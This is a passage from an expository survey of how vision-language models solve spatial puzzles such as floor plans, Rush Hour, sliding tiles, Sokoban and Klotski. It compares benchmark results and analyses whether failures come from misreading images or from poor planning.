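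The researchers then divided the task into steps. A small network, trained on solids of this kind, converted the picture into a list of heights and corner coordinates. A graphics program drew the solid from the required angle, and the vision-language model only had to find the matching option. GPT-4o's score rose to 97.4% on the easy questions and 87.6% on the hard ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' weakness is in perception rather than reasoning. But in this setup GPT-4o no longer had to read the shape precisely or work out how it would look from another side. Giving a model the coordinates without the new drawing would separate errors in reading the shape from errors in rotating it.

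*Spatial-DISE* reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers used a language model to help sort 200 wrong answers from four models by cause, and attributed 72.5% to reasoning and 17.5% to perception. Such labels are hard to trust when the evidence is the tested model's own text. If a model writes that two touching faces of a cube are opposite each other, it may have misunderstood cubes or misread the drawing.

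On the *Spatial-DISE* questions about combining separate parts into a whole, Doubao-1.5-thinking scored 61.9%, people scored 61.1%, and the version of Doubao without reasoning scored 31.0%. Huang and colleagues report that the reasoning model listed edges, angles and connection points and compared them one by one. People, according to the same paper, had to picture the parts moving and took almost a minute over each of the three-dimensional questions. The model's approach resembles Claude's when it copied mazes into text before searching them. Comparing listed features works when a few measurements describe a part completely, which is rarely true of a piece of a photograph.

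Errors compound again in longer assemblies. In a second set of LEGO questions, the model sees the beginning and end of a build, along with a mixture of correct and incorrect stages in between. It must pick the correct stages and put them in order. GPT-5 solved 90% of the puzzles with one missing stage, where guessing gives 50%, and none of the 20 puzzles with eight. Five people solved every puzzle.

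GPT-5's errors were almost all in choosing the stages, since ignoring their order barely changed its score. In eight-stage puzzles, it often failed to tell a correct stage from one with, say, a misplaced brick. About 65% of the stages it chose were correct, against 50% for guessing. If each choice were independent, it would choose all eight correctly only about 3% of the time, or less than once in 20 puzzles. This error rate is therefore enough to explain its score of zero, without a sudden drop in accuracy at that length.

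### Floor plans from photographs

On another assembly task, the best model has matched the human score. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, an AI agent must produce a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs of its interior. The agent has to work out which photographs show the same room and how the rooms connect, much as a jigsaw player works out which pieces touch. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 0.586, the same as the human score, on a scale where 0 is the random baseline and 1 is a perfect plan. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

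The scoring of plans explains at least part of this tie. Half of the score depends on which rooms share a door, but the scoring program in the first version of the test identified rooms only by their rank in size. For example, an apartment's hall might have doors to a living room, a bathroom and a bedroom slightly larger than the hall. If someone draws the hall slightly larger than the bedroom, the two rooms swap labels. The program then counts only one of the three doors as correct and gives 0.2 out of 1 for connections, although every door in the drawing is correct.

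*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first version of the test, reports that people drew every connection correctly but sometimes ranked the sizes wrongly. The second version uses the same components and weights, so the human score of 0.586 probably understates how well people understood the apartments. People also drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments, and the score ignores room shape. A model can match the human score without understanding the layout as well as people do.

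However, the metric can't explain why the models improved so much. In September 2025, most of them scored no better than plans that models had drawn without seeing any photographs. Tools alone don't explain the improvement either. Petersson and colleagues also tested two agents that could write code, look at the photographs again and revise their drawings. These agents did no better than models that replied once, and one never looked at its drawing before submitting it. Newer agents may make better use of the same freedom, and they may also draw better. *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (Gallagher, 2026), an architect's test of 13 models, found that models released in the summer and autumn of 2026 were dramatically better at technical drawing.

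Agents in the second version also keep a notepad from one apartment to the next. Andon Labs reports that the best models use it to record typical layouts, such as which rooms usually open off a hall. That could help an agent guess a connection that no photograph shows. How much the notepad helps is unclear without scores for the same models with it removed.

Familiar material may help, since models have seen far more photographs of apartments than sheets of jigsaw pieces, but it is not enough by itself. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Princeton test in which a model sees four photographs of interiors and has to find the one from a different place. The task is similar to the first step in drawing a floor plan. People got 83.3% right and the best model got 39.7%, but the report does not name the models.

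The simplest difference is the age of the models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.362 on Blueprint-Bench 2 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, so the models that struggled with *JigShape* were also well behind people on floor plans. Anthropic's score then rose to 0.512 with Opus 5.5. The newer models might do much better on jigsaws too, especially if they could write a program to cut up the sheet and compare the edges. A fair comparison would have to test them with and without such tools, because an agent that writes a good jigsaw solver has shown programming skill but may never have matched two pieces by eye.

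## Sliding-block, sliding-tile and box-pushing puzzles

Unlike jigsaw pieces, which players can lift over one another, the pieces in sliding and pushing puzzles have to get past one another on the board, so the order of the moves matters as much as the final arrangement.

### A board that changes with every move

Here is a small Rush Hour position on a 5×5 board. Each letter marks a vehicle two cells long, which can only move along its own line. R, the red car, has to reach the right edge.

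```
. . . . D
. . . . D
. R R . A   exit
. . C . A
. . C B B
```

At first only the red car can move. If it goes right, towards the exit, A blocks it after one cell and it can only come back. D sits above A, so A has to go down, but B is in the way. B can't go left until C has gone up, and the red car is in C's path. The solution therefore starts with the red car moving one cell left, away from the exit. C then goes up three cells, B goes left one, A goes down one, and the red car goes right three. This takes nine one-cell moves, the fewest possible.

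A maze route can also lead away from the goal, but the walls stay put, so a model can read the board once and rely on that reading. In Rush Hour, the vehicles block one another, and each move makes some moves possible and others impossible. Moving C up one cell, for example, frees B but blocks in the red car. The five vehicles can form 72 arrangements, while a player in a 5×5 maze has at most 25 positions.

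In Sokoban, the player has to stand on the opposite side of a box from the direction it needs to move. *Vis2State* (2026) describes a model that misread the target flag as two cells below the box and answered that two downward pushes would solve the puzzle. The flag was actually one row down and one column across, and a wall directly above the box made a downward push impossible. The shortest solution took four pushes, one of which had to move the box further from the flag. Accuracy on this kind of question rose from 57% to 100% when a program searched the legal pushes.

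### Sliding pieces into place

*iVISPAR* (Mayer, Ballout and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation of models on an interactive variant of the 15-puzzle. The pieces are coloured solids, such as a blue sphere or a red pyramid, on a 4×4 board. The model sees the current board and the goal, names a piece and a direction, and then sees the result, for up to 20 moves. The 300 boards hold 2 to 11 pieces and need 2 to 11 moves. Each model played all of them in three formats: a perspective view, a flat view from above, and text.

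| Model | 3D image | 2D image | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.7% | 89.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.7% | 47.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 37.3% | 6.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.7% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.7% | 1.7% | 15.3% |

A solver using A*, a search method that tries the most promising moves first, finds a shortest solution to every board. Thirty people played the 3D version by typing the same commands and did better than all the models, most of which performed close to the level of a player making random legal moves. However, the people had the advantage of being able to remember the whole game, while the models saw only the last two steps.

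The boards were the same in every format, so Claude's drop from 90% to 29% must come mostly from misreading the perspective view. The text scores are harder to explain, because the three commercial models did worse with text than with the flat image, while the three open models did better. Mayer and colleagues suspect that training on flat images helped. They also found that extra pieces lowered scores more in the image formats, while longer solutions lowered them more in text.

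These boards never require a piece to take a detour to make way for another, the requirement that makes Rush Hour hard. At least five of the 16 cells are empty, and the researchers kept only boards whose shortest solution equals the sum of the pieces' separate distances to their goals.

Tiles get in each other's way in an ordinary 8-puzzle. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 random 8-puzzles as text and accepted any solution. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% with a plain prompt and 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in total. The main failures were illegal moves and loops.

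Schepanowski and Ling then removed much of the state tracking from the task. A program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves, although no 8-puzzle needs more than 31. They take this as evidence of weak planning. Oddly, though, GPT-5-Thinking did worse with this help than without it. In the assisted version it saw only the current board, the legal moves and its previous move, so it had to make a new plan at every step and could easily undo its previous move.

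A year later, the best models solved every sliding-tile puzzle in a similar test. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) used 4×4 boards written as text, some with up to three fixed blocks. The model had to give its whole plan in one reply, without tools. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each attempted 320 boards three times, with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and all 960 plans from each model were legal and reached the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 solved about 84%, and Haiku 4.5 solved 56%.

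Only 27% of Astra's plans, 24% of Fable's and 10% of Opus's were as short as possible. On a further set of boards needing 50 or 60 moves, the three models again solved every board, but their plans were on average 71 to 99 moves longer than necessary.

Cheng and Ling chose boards on which a shortest solution never has to move a tile away from its place, and they note that this leaves out one of the difficulties of the 15-puzzle. Every slide moves one tile either one step closer to its place or one step further away, so on these boards half of the moves beyond the shortest solution must be steps away. Astra's plans for the longest boards contained about 35 such steps on average and still put every tile in its place. The test doesn't show whether the models can find a detour when a board requires one, but they can clearly keep track of the tiles through a long series of detours.

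### Six puzzles at three levels

The broadest comparison of puzzle types from images comes from VGAU-Diag, which Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, published in August 2026. It has 100 puzzles in each of six families:

- **Maze**: find the way to the goal, where only one route exists.
- **Sokoban**: push a single box onto its target.
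- **Path**: list, in order, which of five lettered cells lie on the route between two triangles.
- **Onet**: clear a board of fruit by removing matching pairs. A line with at most two turns must join each pair without crossing other fruit.
- **Parking**: get the red car out, as in Rush Hour.
- **Klotski**: bring a 2×2 block to its goal on a board with 19 other blocks and two empty cells.

The model writes out a complete solution, and a program checks it. Each family appears to have 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard puzzles, judging by the increments between scores. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with the original image and with a coordinate grid drawn over it. Each cell gives values for the easy, medium and hard levels, in that order. Lengths are counted in moves, except for Onet, where they are counted in pairs removed.

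| Puzzle | Board | Solution length | Original image | With grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 10×10 | 1–6 / 7–17 / 18–30 | 100 / 83.3 / 74% | 100 / 76.6 / 72% |
| Sokoban | 10×10 | 1–8 / 10–16 / 20–39 | 40 / 3.3 / 2% | 90 / 60 / 58% |
| Path | 10×10 | 2–5 / 8–14 / 18–25 | 80 / 46.6 / 16% | 90 / 70 / 42% |
| Onet | 6×6 | 4–6 / 7–10 / 12–16 | 100 / 83.3 / 32% | 100 / 90 / 36% |
| Parking | 8×8 | 1–5 / 8–16 / 18–34 | 85 / 90 / 20% | 95 / 76.6 / 26% |
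| Klotski | 6×6 | 1–4 / 6–10 / 15–20 | 100 / 46.6 / 2% | 95 / 60 / 2% |

Solution length explains little of the difference between puzzle families. Hard Klotski puzzles take 15 to 20 moves and hard mazes take 18 to 30, yet GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 50 hard mazes and only one of the 50 hard Klotski boards. Within each family, puzzles with longer solutions were generally harder. The exception was Parking, where scores were higher at the medium level than at the easy one, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

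### What the coordinate grid changes

The grid consists of thin red lines along the cell boundaries and a row and column number printed in each cell. It gives the model only the cells' coordinates, not their contents or the legal moves.

That was enough to raise GPT-5.4's score on hard Sokoban from 1 puzzle in 50 to 29. Those solutions are 20 to 39 moves long, so the model could plan and track the box that far once it had the position of everything. Most of its failures on the original images must have come from misreading them. The low score on easy Sokoban, where solutions take eight moves or fewer, supports the same conclusion.

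GPT-5.4 could read a 10×10 maze but not a 10×10 Sokoban board, probably because the pictures differ. In a maze, a model can describe a route as following a narrow passage until it turns. On Sokoban's open floor, it has to count cells to know when the player is behind the box and when the box has reached the target's column. If this is right, the grid should help least where a model already finds its way without counting. Consistent with this, GPT-5.4's maze scores did not improve with the grid.

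With the grid, GPT-5.4 still solved only one hard Klotski puzzle in 50. Trouble locating rows and columns therefore doesn't explain its failures there, but the result doesn't prove that poor planning does. Numbering the cells doesn't show which ones belong to the same block, and a Klotski board holds 20 blocks packed edge to edge. A model that mistakes two single blocks for one long one will plan illegal moves with or without the grid. Giving the model a text list of the blocks and their cells would separate such misreadings from poor planning.

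Klotski's 20 blocks also allow far more states than Sokoban does in this test. A model has to update and check many more positions to know which moves are legal. A 10×10 Sokoban board with one box has at most 9,900 combinations of player and box positions, so the hard Sokoban puzzles here need only a small search, however hard the game is on boards of unlimited size.

A third possible cause is the token limit, which Zhu and colleagues set at 8,192 per reply. If a model writes down all 20 Klotski blocks at ten tokens each, one state takes 200 tokens, and the limit allows about 40 states. That is enough for a 20-move solution found on the first attempt, but not for much searching. The prompts also asked for only brief reasoning, and the listed settings don't include reasoning effort, which made a large difference to GPT-5.4 on MazeBench.

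The same token limit makes the improvement from grids harder to interpret. On MazeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 7,300 tokens per maze, close to the maximum here. A model that is given coordinates has less to write before it can start searching, so a grid could raise scores by saving tokens as well as by preventing misreadings. In both cases the difficulty is in extracting the board from the image, but a higher token limit might have produced some of the same improvement.

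### Shortest solutions and any solution

Where solutions can differ in length, a puzzle counts as solved in the scores above only if the solution is the shortest possible. An appendix gives the results for four of the families when any legal solution counts. The table shows these results for the four commercial models, again as easy, medium and hard.

| Model and image | Maze | Sokoban | Parking | Klotski |
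| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, original | 100 / 83.3 / 74% | 40 / 10 / 4% | 85 / 90 / 20% | 100 / 46.6 / 2% |
| GPT-5.4, grid | 100 / 76.6 / 72% | 90 / 70 / 60% | 95 / 76.6 / 26% | 95 / 60 / 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 75 / 20 / 24% | 60 / 23.3 / 2% | 30 / 6.6 / 0% | 55 / 3.3 / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, grid | 100 / 93.3 / 82% | 85 / 70 / 42% | 85 / 26.6 / 0% | 90 / 13.3 / 0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, original | 80 / 43.3 / 28% | 55 / 20 / 6% | 35 / 10 / 0% | 45 / 10 / 0% |
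| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, grid | 100 / 93.3 / 92% | 100 / 100 / 52% | 100 / 80 / 18% | 90 / 36.6 / 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, original | 70 / 3.3 / 0% | 30 / 3.3 / 2% | 95 / 73.3 / 14% | 60 / 0 / 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, grid | 100 / 100 / 98% | 100 / 86.6 / 58% | 100 / 90 / 18% | 100 / 3.3 / 0% |

GPT-5.4 scored a few points lower in Sokoban under the stricter rule, and its other scores did not change. When it failed a hard Klotski puzzle, it had not reached a solution even by a longer route.

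The rule mattered much more for other models. With the grid, Doubao solved 52% of the hard Sokoban levels but found a shortest solution to only 28%. On medium Parking puzzles with the original image, Qwen3.6-Plus solved 73.3% but found a shortest solution to only 16.6%. With the grid, it scored 90% under both rules. The grid mostly made Qwen's solutions shorter, though the strict scores alone would make it look as if the grid had taught Qwen to solve the puzzles.

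Reading the image was the main obstacle for Qwen on mazes. Its score on hard mazes rose from zero to 98%, higher than GPT-5.4's. No model made comparable progress on hard Klotski, where GPT-5.4 solved one board, the only success in the table.

### Showing the board after every move

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with a new picture after each move, which should help if the difficulty lies in keeping track of the board. The model named one move, a program drew the resulting board, and the model named the next. Its score rose from 40% to 55% on easy Sokoban, but fell from 74% to zero on hard mazes and from 46.6% to 6.6% on medium Klotski.

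The conditions were much stricter than in ordinary interactive play. An attempt ended if the model made an illegal move or used more moves than the shortest solution, so it could not recover from a wrong turn. The printed prompts for this format also forbid explanations, so the model saw pictures but could not reason in writing. The low scores reflect these rules more than they show whether seeing the board helps.

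### Pictures the models draw for themselves

A program drew the grid in these tests. Some newer models, called *unified multimodal models*, can generate images as well as read them, so they could in principle draw the grid themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested ten of these models on the easy puzzles in three ways. In the first, the model draws a coordinate grid on the puzzle and then reasons in text. In the second, it draws the board after each move, an approach that *MentisOculi* (2026) also tests on Rush Hour. In the third, it draws the solution directly, for example as a red line through the maze.

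Google's Nano Banana 2 was the strongest of the ten. The table compares its scores with those it got when reasoning in text about the original image and when using a correct grid from the program.

| Easy puzzles | Original image | Own grid | Own board after each move | Own drawing of the solution | Correct grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 35% | 55% | 10% | 15% | 85% |
| Sokoban | 20% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
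| Path | 25% | 50% | 30% | 45% | 90% |
| Onet | 35% | 70% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| Parking | 10% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Klotski | 10% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |

Nano Banana 2 did better in every puzzle family when it drew its own grid. Drawing the board after each move mostly hurt performance, perhaps because an error in one picture carries over to the next.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding pictures, not producing them. They point to the eight open models, which in 36 of 48 comparisons scored no higher with a correct grid than with the grid they had drawn. But in many of those cases both scores were zero, which is weak evidence about any particular skill, since a model that can't plan will fail even with a perfect picture.

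Nano Banana 2 doesn't fit the conclusion well. Averaged over the six families, it scored 22.5% with the original image, 45% with its own grid and 72.5% with the correct one. Its own grids therefore raised its score by 22.5 points, but errors in them kept it from gaining another 27.5. LongCat-Next, an open model, showed a similar gap, solving 20% of easy mazes with its own grid and 60% with the correct one.

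A picture of the wrong puzzle can also hurt a model's performance more than random noise does. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70% of easy mazes unaided. When the researchers gave it extra images in place of a correct grid, it solved 60% with random noise, 15% with a picture of a different maze and 83% with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2. The model evidently relied more on a plausible picture than on the original puzzle. Noise had a less consistent effect than the paper suggests, however, since it raised the same model's score on easy Parking puzzles from 70% to 88%.

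### A clue in the number of steps

Tests with noise also revealed a flaw in how researchers had been testing the step-by-step method. Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, solved 5% of easy Parking puzzles by reasoning in text, but 27% when it worked one move at a time and saw noise instead of a board after each move. The noise can't have helped, so some other part of the procedure must have raised the score.

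The test program looked up the length of the shortest solution and asked for exactly that many moves. Zhu and colleagues took this procedure from earlier evaluations, and they name UniG2U-Bench as one that reported gains from it. Knowing the length helps a lot on easy boards. If nothing stands between the red car and the exit, the answer is just "right" repeated that many times. This is probably why Parking benefited most.

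In a corrected version, the model estimated after each move how many moves remained and stopped when its estimate reached zero. Show-o2's score on easy Parking fell from 56.6% to 0%, and LLaDA2.0-Uni's fell from 40% to 0%. Nearly all the open models' other gains from drawing each step also disappeared.

Some of that fall may come from the correction itself, because a model now has to judge its distance from the goal after every move. It fails if it stops one move early, even when every move was right. Letting it continue until the game engine detects a solution, with a generous limit on moves, would remove the clue without requiring that judgment.

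The runs in which a program drew each board also stopped at the shortest length, so they contained the same clue. Several small models did suspiciously well in them. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 65% of easy Parking puzzles in these runs, compared with 10% when reasoning in text, but none of the medium ones.

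## The same board tested stage by stage, as image and as text

When a model fails a Sokoban level, it may have misread the board, misjudged a move, lost track of the boxes or planned badly. To tell these apart, researchers give it the same board twice, once as an image and once as a text grid, and ask about each stage of the work as well as for a solution. For any task s, the *visual cost* is

visual cost(s) = accuracy on s from text − accuracy on s from the image.

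If a model solves 60% of levels from text and 45% from images, its score drops 15 percentage points when it has to read the board from an image. The 40% of levels it fails from text must have some other cause, which can include misreading the text grid.

### Earlier paired tests

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, gave models multiple-choice questions as text, as an image, or as both. Their test, SpatialEval, includes mazes with the route already drawn in, with the same kinds of question that Balachandran and colleagues asked. Given only the image, few models did much better than guessing. When models had both formats, removing the image or replacing it with random noise often raised their scores. The images clearly hindered these models, but SpatialEval had no separate questions to show which step went wrong.

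*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added such questions to mazes and to Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 68% of 3×3 mazes and 23% of 8×8 mazes. It scored only 58% on whether a given cell was safe to enter, but 74% on the result of a whole series of moves. Guessing would score 50% on either task. The second task ought to depend on the first, so the questions did not isolate the skills cleanly. Perhaps GPT-4o had trouble finding the cell in question.

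Wu and colleagues also trained LLaVA, an open model, on 10,000 examples of each task. Its maze score rose from 5% to 60%, while its accuracy on single cells rose only from 49% to 53%. Training on the final task can therefore raise a model's score without showing which skill the model lacked.

*Seeing Without Understanding* (Jin, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reading, rule-following and looking ahead separately in board games, including chess. When models misread a board, neighbouring pieces tended to shift together in the same direction. A counting error would have this effect. For example, a model that skips an empty row near the top of a chessboard would place every piece below it one row too high, but in the same arrangement. In Sokoban, a plan based on such a reading could look sensible but fail because the model has shifted the player and the box together but not a wall.

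The models also broke rules on boards they had read perfectly. They were much better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a move was possible. Checking is probably easier because the piece's final position is given, whereas predicting requires finding the destination and anything in the way. Jin and colleagues found that neither stronger models nor step-by-step instructions fixed these problems. The best models of late 2026 have largely overcome them, at least on small Sokoban boards.

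### How GridProbe assigns a bottleneck

The evidence for that comes from GridProbe, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in November 2026. It has 225 Sokoban levels on boards from 6×6 to 10×10, counting the outer wall. The reference solutions have a median of 19 moves, six of them pushes. The prompts for images and text grids are identical except where they describe the format. Models also locate cells on images that have row and column numbers printed along the border. The state-tracking questions always include these numbers to avoid testing counting again.

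Each model gets one primary bottleneck, by three rules applied in order:

1. **Rule application**, if the model's accuracy on single moves from text is not significantly above 40%, the most it can score without ever predicting a blocked move.
2. **Visual perception**, if it passes that check but has a significant visual cost both on naming or locating cells and on interactive solving.
3. **Planning**, if neither of the other labels applies.

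The text version comes first because a model that can't apply the rules to a text grid would still fail if it read images perfectly. Solving the puzzle is the only test of planning, so a failure is labelled a planning failure only after other causes have been ruled out.

Each group of scores in this table gives the image score before the text score. For locating a cell, the middle score is for the image with printed row and column numbers.

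| Model | Locating a cell | One move | Sokoban, single-turn | Sokoban, interactive | Bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 / 97.9 / 99.2% | 99.4 / 98.2% | 61.8 / 66.2% | 81.3 / 85.3% | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 / 99.9 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 82.2 / 80.0% | 87.1 / 84.0% | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 / 75.4 / 83.3% | 50.0 / 81.0% | 1.3 / 8.9% | 5.8 / 32.4% | Perception |
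| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 / 88.8 / 81.2% | 28.7 / 28.7% | 0 / 0% | 0.4 / 0.4% | Rules |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 / 82.9 / 24.6% | 20.7 / 22.0% | 0.9 / 0% | 0 / 0% | Rules |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 / 28.7 / 24.6% | 23.7 / 30.0% | 0 / 0% | 0.4 / 5.3% | Rules |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 0.8 / 13.3 / 4.2% | 19.7 / 20.3% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | Rules |

The five open models all solve almost nothing from images in a single turn, but they differ widely on the earlier steps.

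### Planning failures in the strongest models

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did about as well in Sokoban from images as from text, so misreading pictures explains little of their failure. GPT-6.1 did worse with more boxes in both formats. In a single turn, it solved 79% of one-box levels and 45% of three-box levels from images, and 77% and 53% from text.

Some of GPT-6.1's single-turn failures are probably state-tracking errors. When given an image of the board and a list of moves to follow, it gave the correct final position 87.9% of the time, while Gemini was always right. GPT-6.1 also gained 19.5 points from seeing the board again every few moves, compared with 4.9 for Gemini.

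Interactive play leaves little to track, yet the two models still failed 140 of their 900 interactive attempts across both formats, and 131 of those failures ended in a deadlock. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of weak planning. That is the most likely explanation, though the share of deadlocks also partly reflects interactive play itself. Gemini reached a deadlock in 26 of its 450 single-turn plans but in 60 of its 450 interactive attempts. A faulty single-turn plan may end before the puzzle is solved, whereas an interactive player has to keep moving and has more chances to create a deadlock.

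Of the 37 deadlocks that GPT-6.1 reached in single-turn plans from images, 24 came from pushing a box into a corner or against a wall with no target along it. A player who knows where the box is can spot these without searching far ahead. GPT-6.1 may have failed to track the box's position over the course of a single-turn plan.

Mazes have no deadlocks, and GPT-6.1 solved 89.3% of them from images in a single turn, while Gemini solved 97.8%. In interactive play, GPT-6.1 solved 99.6% and Gemini solved all of them, from text as well. Zhang and colleagues still label both models as limited by planning in mazes, because their rules have no category for a model without a bottleneck. For Gemini, the label could apply only to the five single-turn mazes it missed.

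The evidence for ruling out earlier steps is also weaker on larger boards. The two commercial models answered the single-move and tracking questions only on 6×6 and 8×8 boards, but a third of the Sokoban levels are 10×10. GPT-6.1's accuracy at locating cells fell from 95.0% on 6×6 boards to 79.6% on 12×12.

### Counting rows and columns

A problem reading the board can affect every later stage. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located 83.3% of cells from text but only 23.3% from images. Adding printed row and column numbers raised the image score to 75.4%, with the contents of the cells unchanged. The model could apparently see the marked cell but couldn't count its row and column.

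Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy across four drawing styles fell from 40.4% on 6×6 boards to 8.8% on 12×12 boards, where there is more to count. Also, 47% of the wrong answers named a cell directly next to the correct one (75% for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct). Drawing lines between the cells helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking much less than numbers did, raising its score from 13.8% to 23.3%.

Resolution is unlikely to be the main problem. The images are 768 pixels square, which gives Qwen3-VL 24×24 visual tokens, or about four per cell even on a 12×12 board that fills the image.

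Vision-language models have long been poor at counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that five models counted the rows and columns on chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi boards correctly only 2.26% of the time. Even GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of cells on maze images with flat colours and no grid lines, though printed numbers raised that to 88.8%.

An experiment in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) may explain why printed coordinates help so much. Three models transcribed images of 15×15 grids of filled and empty cells. One version showed the cells as dots and # signs, the other as white and black squares. The models scored 34 to 54 points higher with the characters on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses filled cells or reports ones that don't exist. So these models could read a board from pixels, provided it looked like text, and printed coordinates turn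 part of the counting problem into a text-reading problem.

Mistakes in locating objects on the board led to errors in later tasks. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrongly predicted the result of a single move from an image, it had also put the player in the wrong place 78% of the time. In many of these wrong answers, the model predicted that the player would walk forward when a wall or a box was in the way, because it had applied the movement rule to the wrong part of the board.

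In the tracking task, Zhang and colleagues compare each position the model gives with the one it gave just before, so an early mistake counts only once, even if it makes every later position wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking made a new error on 22.7% of moves into walls when given the board as an image and 7.3% when given it as text. Blocked moves are hard because the model has to identify exactly which cell lies ahead.

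The printed numbers also helped with whole puzzles, as the coordinate overlay did for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score rose from 13.8% to 38.7% on single-turn mazes and from 5.8% to 18.7% on interactive Sokoban, closing 71% and 48% of the gap between its image and text scores.

### Knowing a rule and applying it to a board

The four models with the "rules" label failed to predict single moves even from text. Blocked moves made up 60% of the questions, but none of the four predicted a blocked move more than 21% of the time.

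Zhang and colleagues then removed the board and described only the two cells ahead of the player, for example a box with another box behind it. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct now got 98.3% of the outcomes right, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. These three models could apply the rules but failed to find the two relevant cells on a full board. MiniCPM-V 4.6 scored 22.7% and never predicted a blocked move, so it seems unable to apply the rules at all.

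For the Qwen models, much of the problem was answering without reasoning tokens. The prompt asked for a short answer with no explanation. The Instruct models answered immediately, while the Thinking model reasoned first. The 8B Instruct and Thinking models share an architecture, but they scored 22.0% and 81.0% respectively on single moves from text. The text-only model Qwen3-8B showed almost the same gap, scoring 22.3% with reasoning switched off and 85.7% with it on. Poor "rule application" is therefore partly a result of answering without reasoning. Other causes must also contribute, because InternVL3.5-8B did reason and still scored only 30.0%.

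In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) used a different method to separate errors in reading the board from errors in applying the rules. He showed 14 models finished boards from four strategy games, first with the usual rules and then with the rules reversed. The models were consistently more accurate with the usual rules. Misreading a board should reduce accuracy under either set of rules, so the difference suggests that models fall back on familiar rules when the prompt gives them new ones.

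### Why a hard puzzle hides misreading

If a model can't solve a puzzle even from text, its score has almost no room to fall when it gets an image instead. The visual cost can never be larger than the text score. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking shows the effect:

| Task | Text | Image | Visual cost | Image score as a share of text score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, single-turn | 8.9% | 1.3% | 7.6 points | 15% |
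| Sokoban, interactive | 32.4% | 5.8% | 26.6 points | 18% |
| Maze, single-turn | 48.9% | 13.8% | 35.1 points | 28% |
| Maze, interactive | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 points | 55% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the performance loss rises from 7.6 to 37.7 points, but that comparison changes both the puzzle and the format. When only the puzzle changes, the loss rises from 7.6 to 35.1 points in single-turn play and from 26.6 to 37.7 in interactive play.

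The last column, calculated from their scores, shows that switching from text to images eliminated 85% of the model's success in single-turn Sokoban but only 45% in interactive mazes. Misreading the board caused the largest proportional loss where the absolute gap between text and image scores was smallest. This makes sense because a player who walks into a wall in an interactive maze wastes a move and can try another direction, while a misplaced push in Sokoban may end the game. A small gap on a hard puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model reads the board well.

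InternVL3.5-8B is an even clearer case. It solved at most 5.3% of Sokoban levels in any setting, so misreading the image could barely lower its score. In interactive mazes it solved 65.8% from text and 8.9% from images, a drop of 56.9 points. It still has the "rules" label for mazes because it predicted only 39.0% of single maze moves correctly from text. That label is hard to accept when the model solved two-thirds of interactive mazes from text. Blocked moves do little harm in those mazes, so reading the image was the bigger problem.

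### Training the vision module alone

To test their diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions that required it to read a board. The model had to locate a marked cell, say what a given cell contained or copy the whole board as text. No question involved a move, a rule or a plan. The training changed only the vision encoder and the projector, so any improvement in solving had to come from what these two parts passed to the language model.

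| Task | Image, before | Image, after | Text, before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating a cell | 23.3% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Predicting one move | 50.0% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Tracking the player | 43.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Sokoban, single-turn | 1.3% | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Maze, single-turn | 13.8% | 67.1% | 48.9% |

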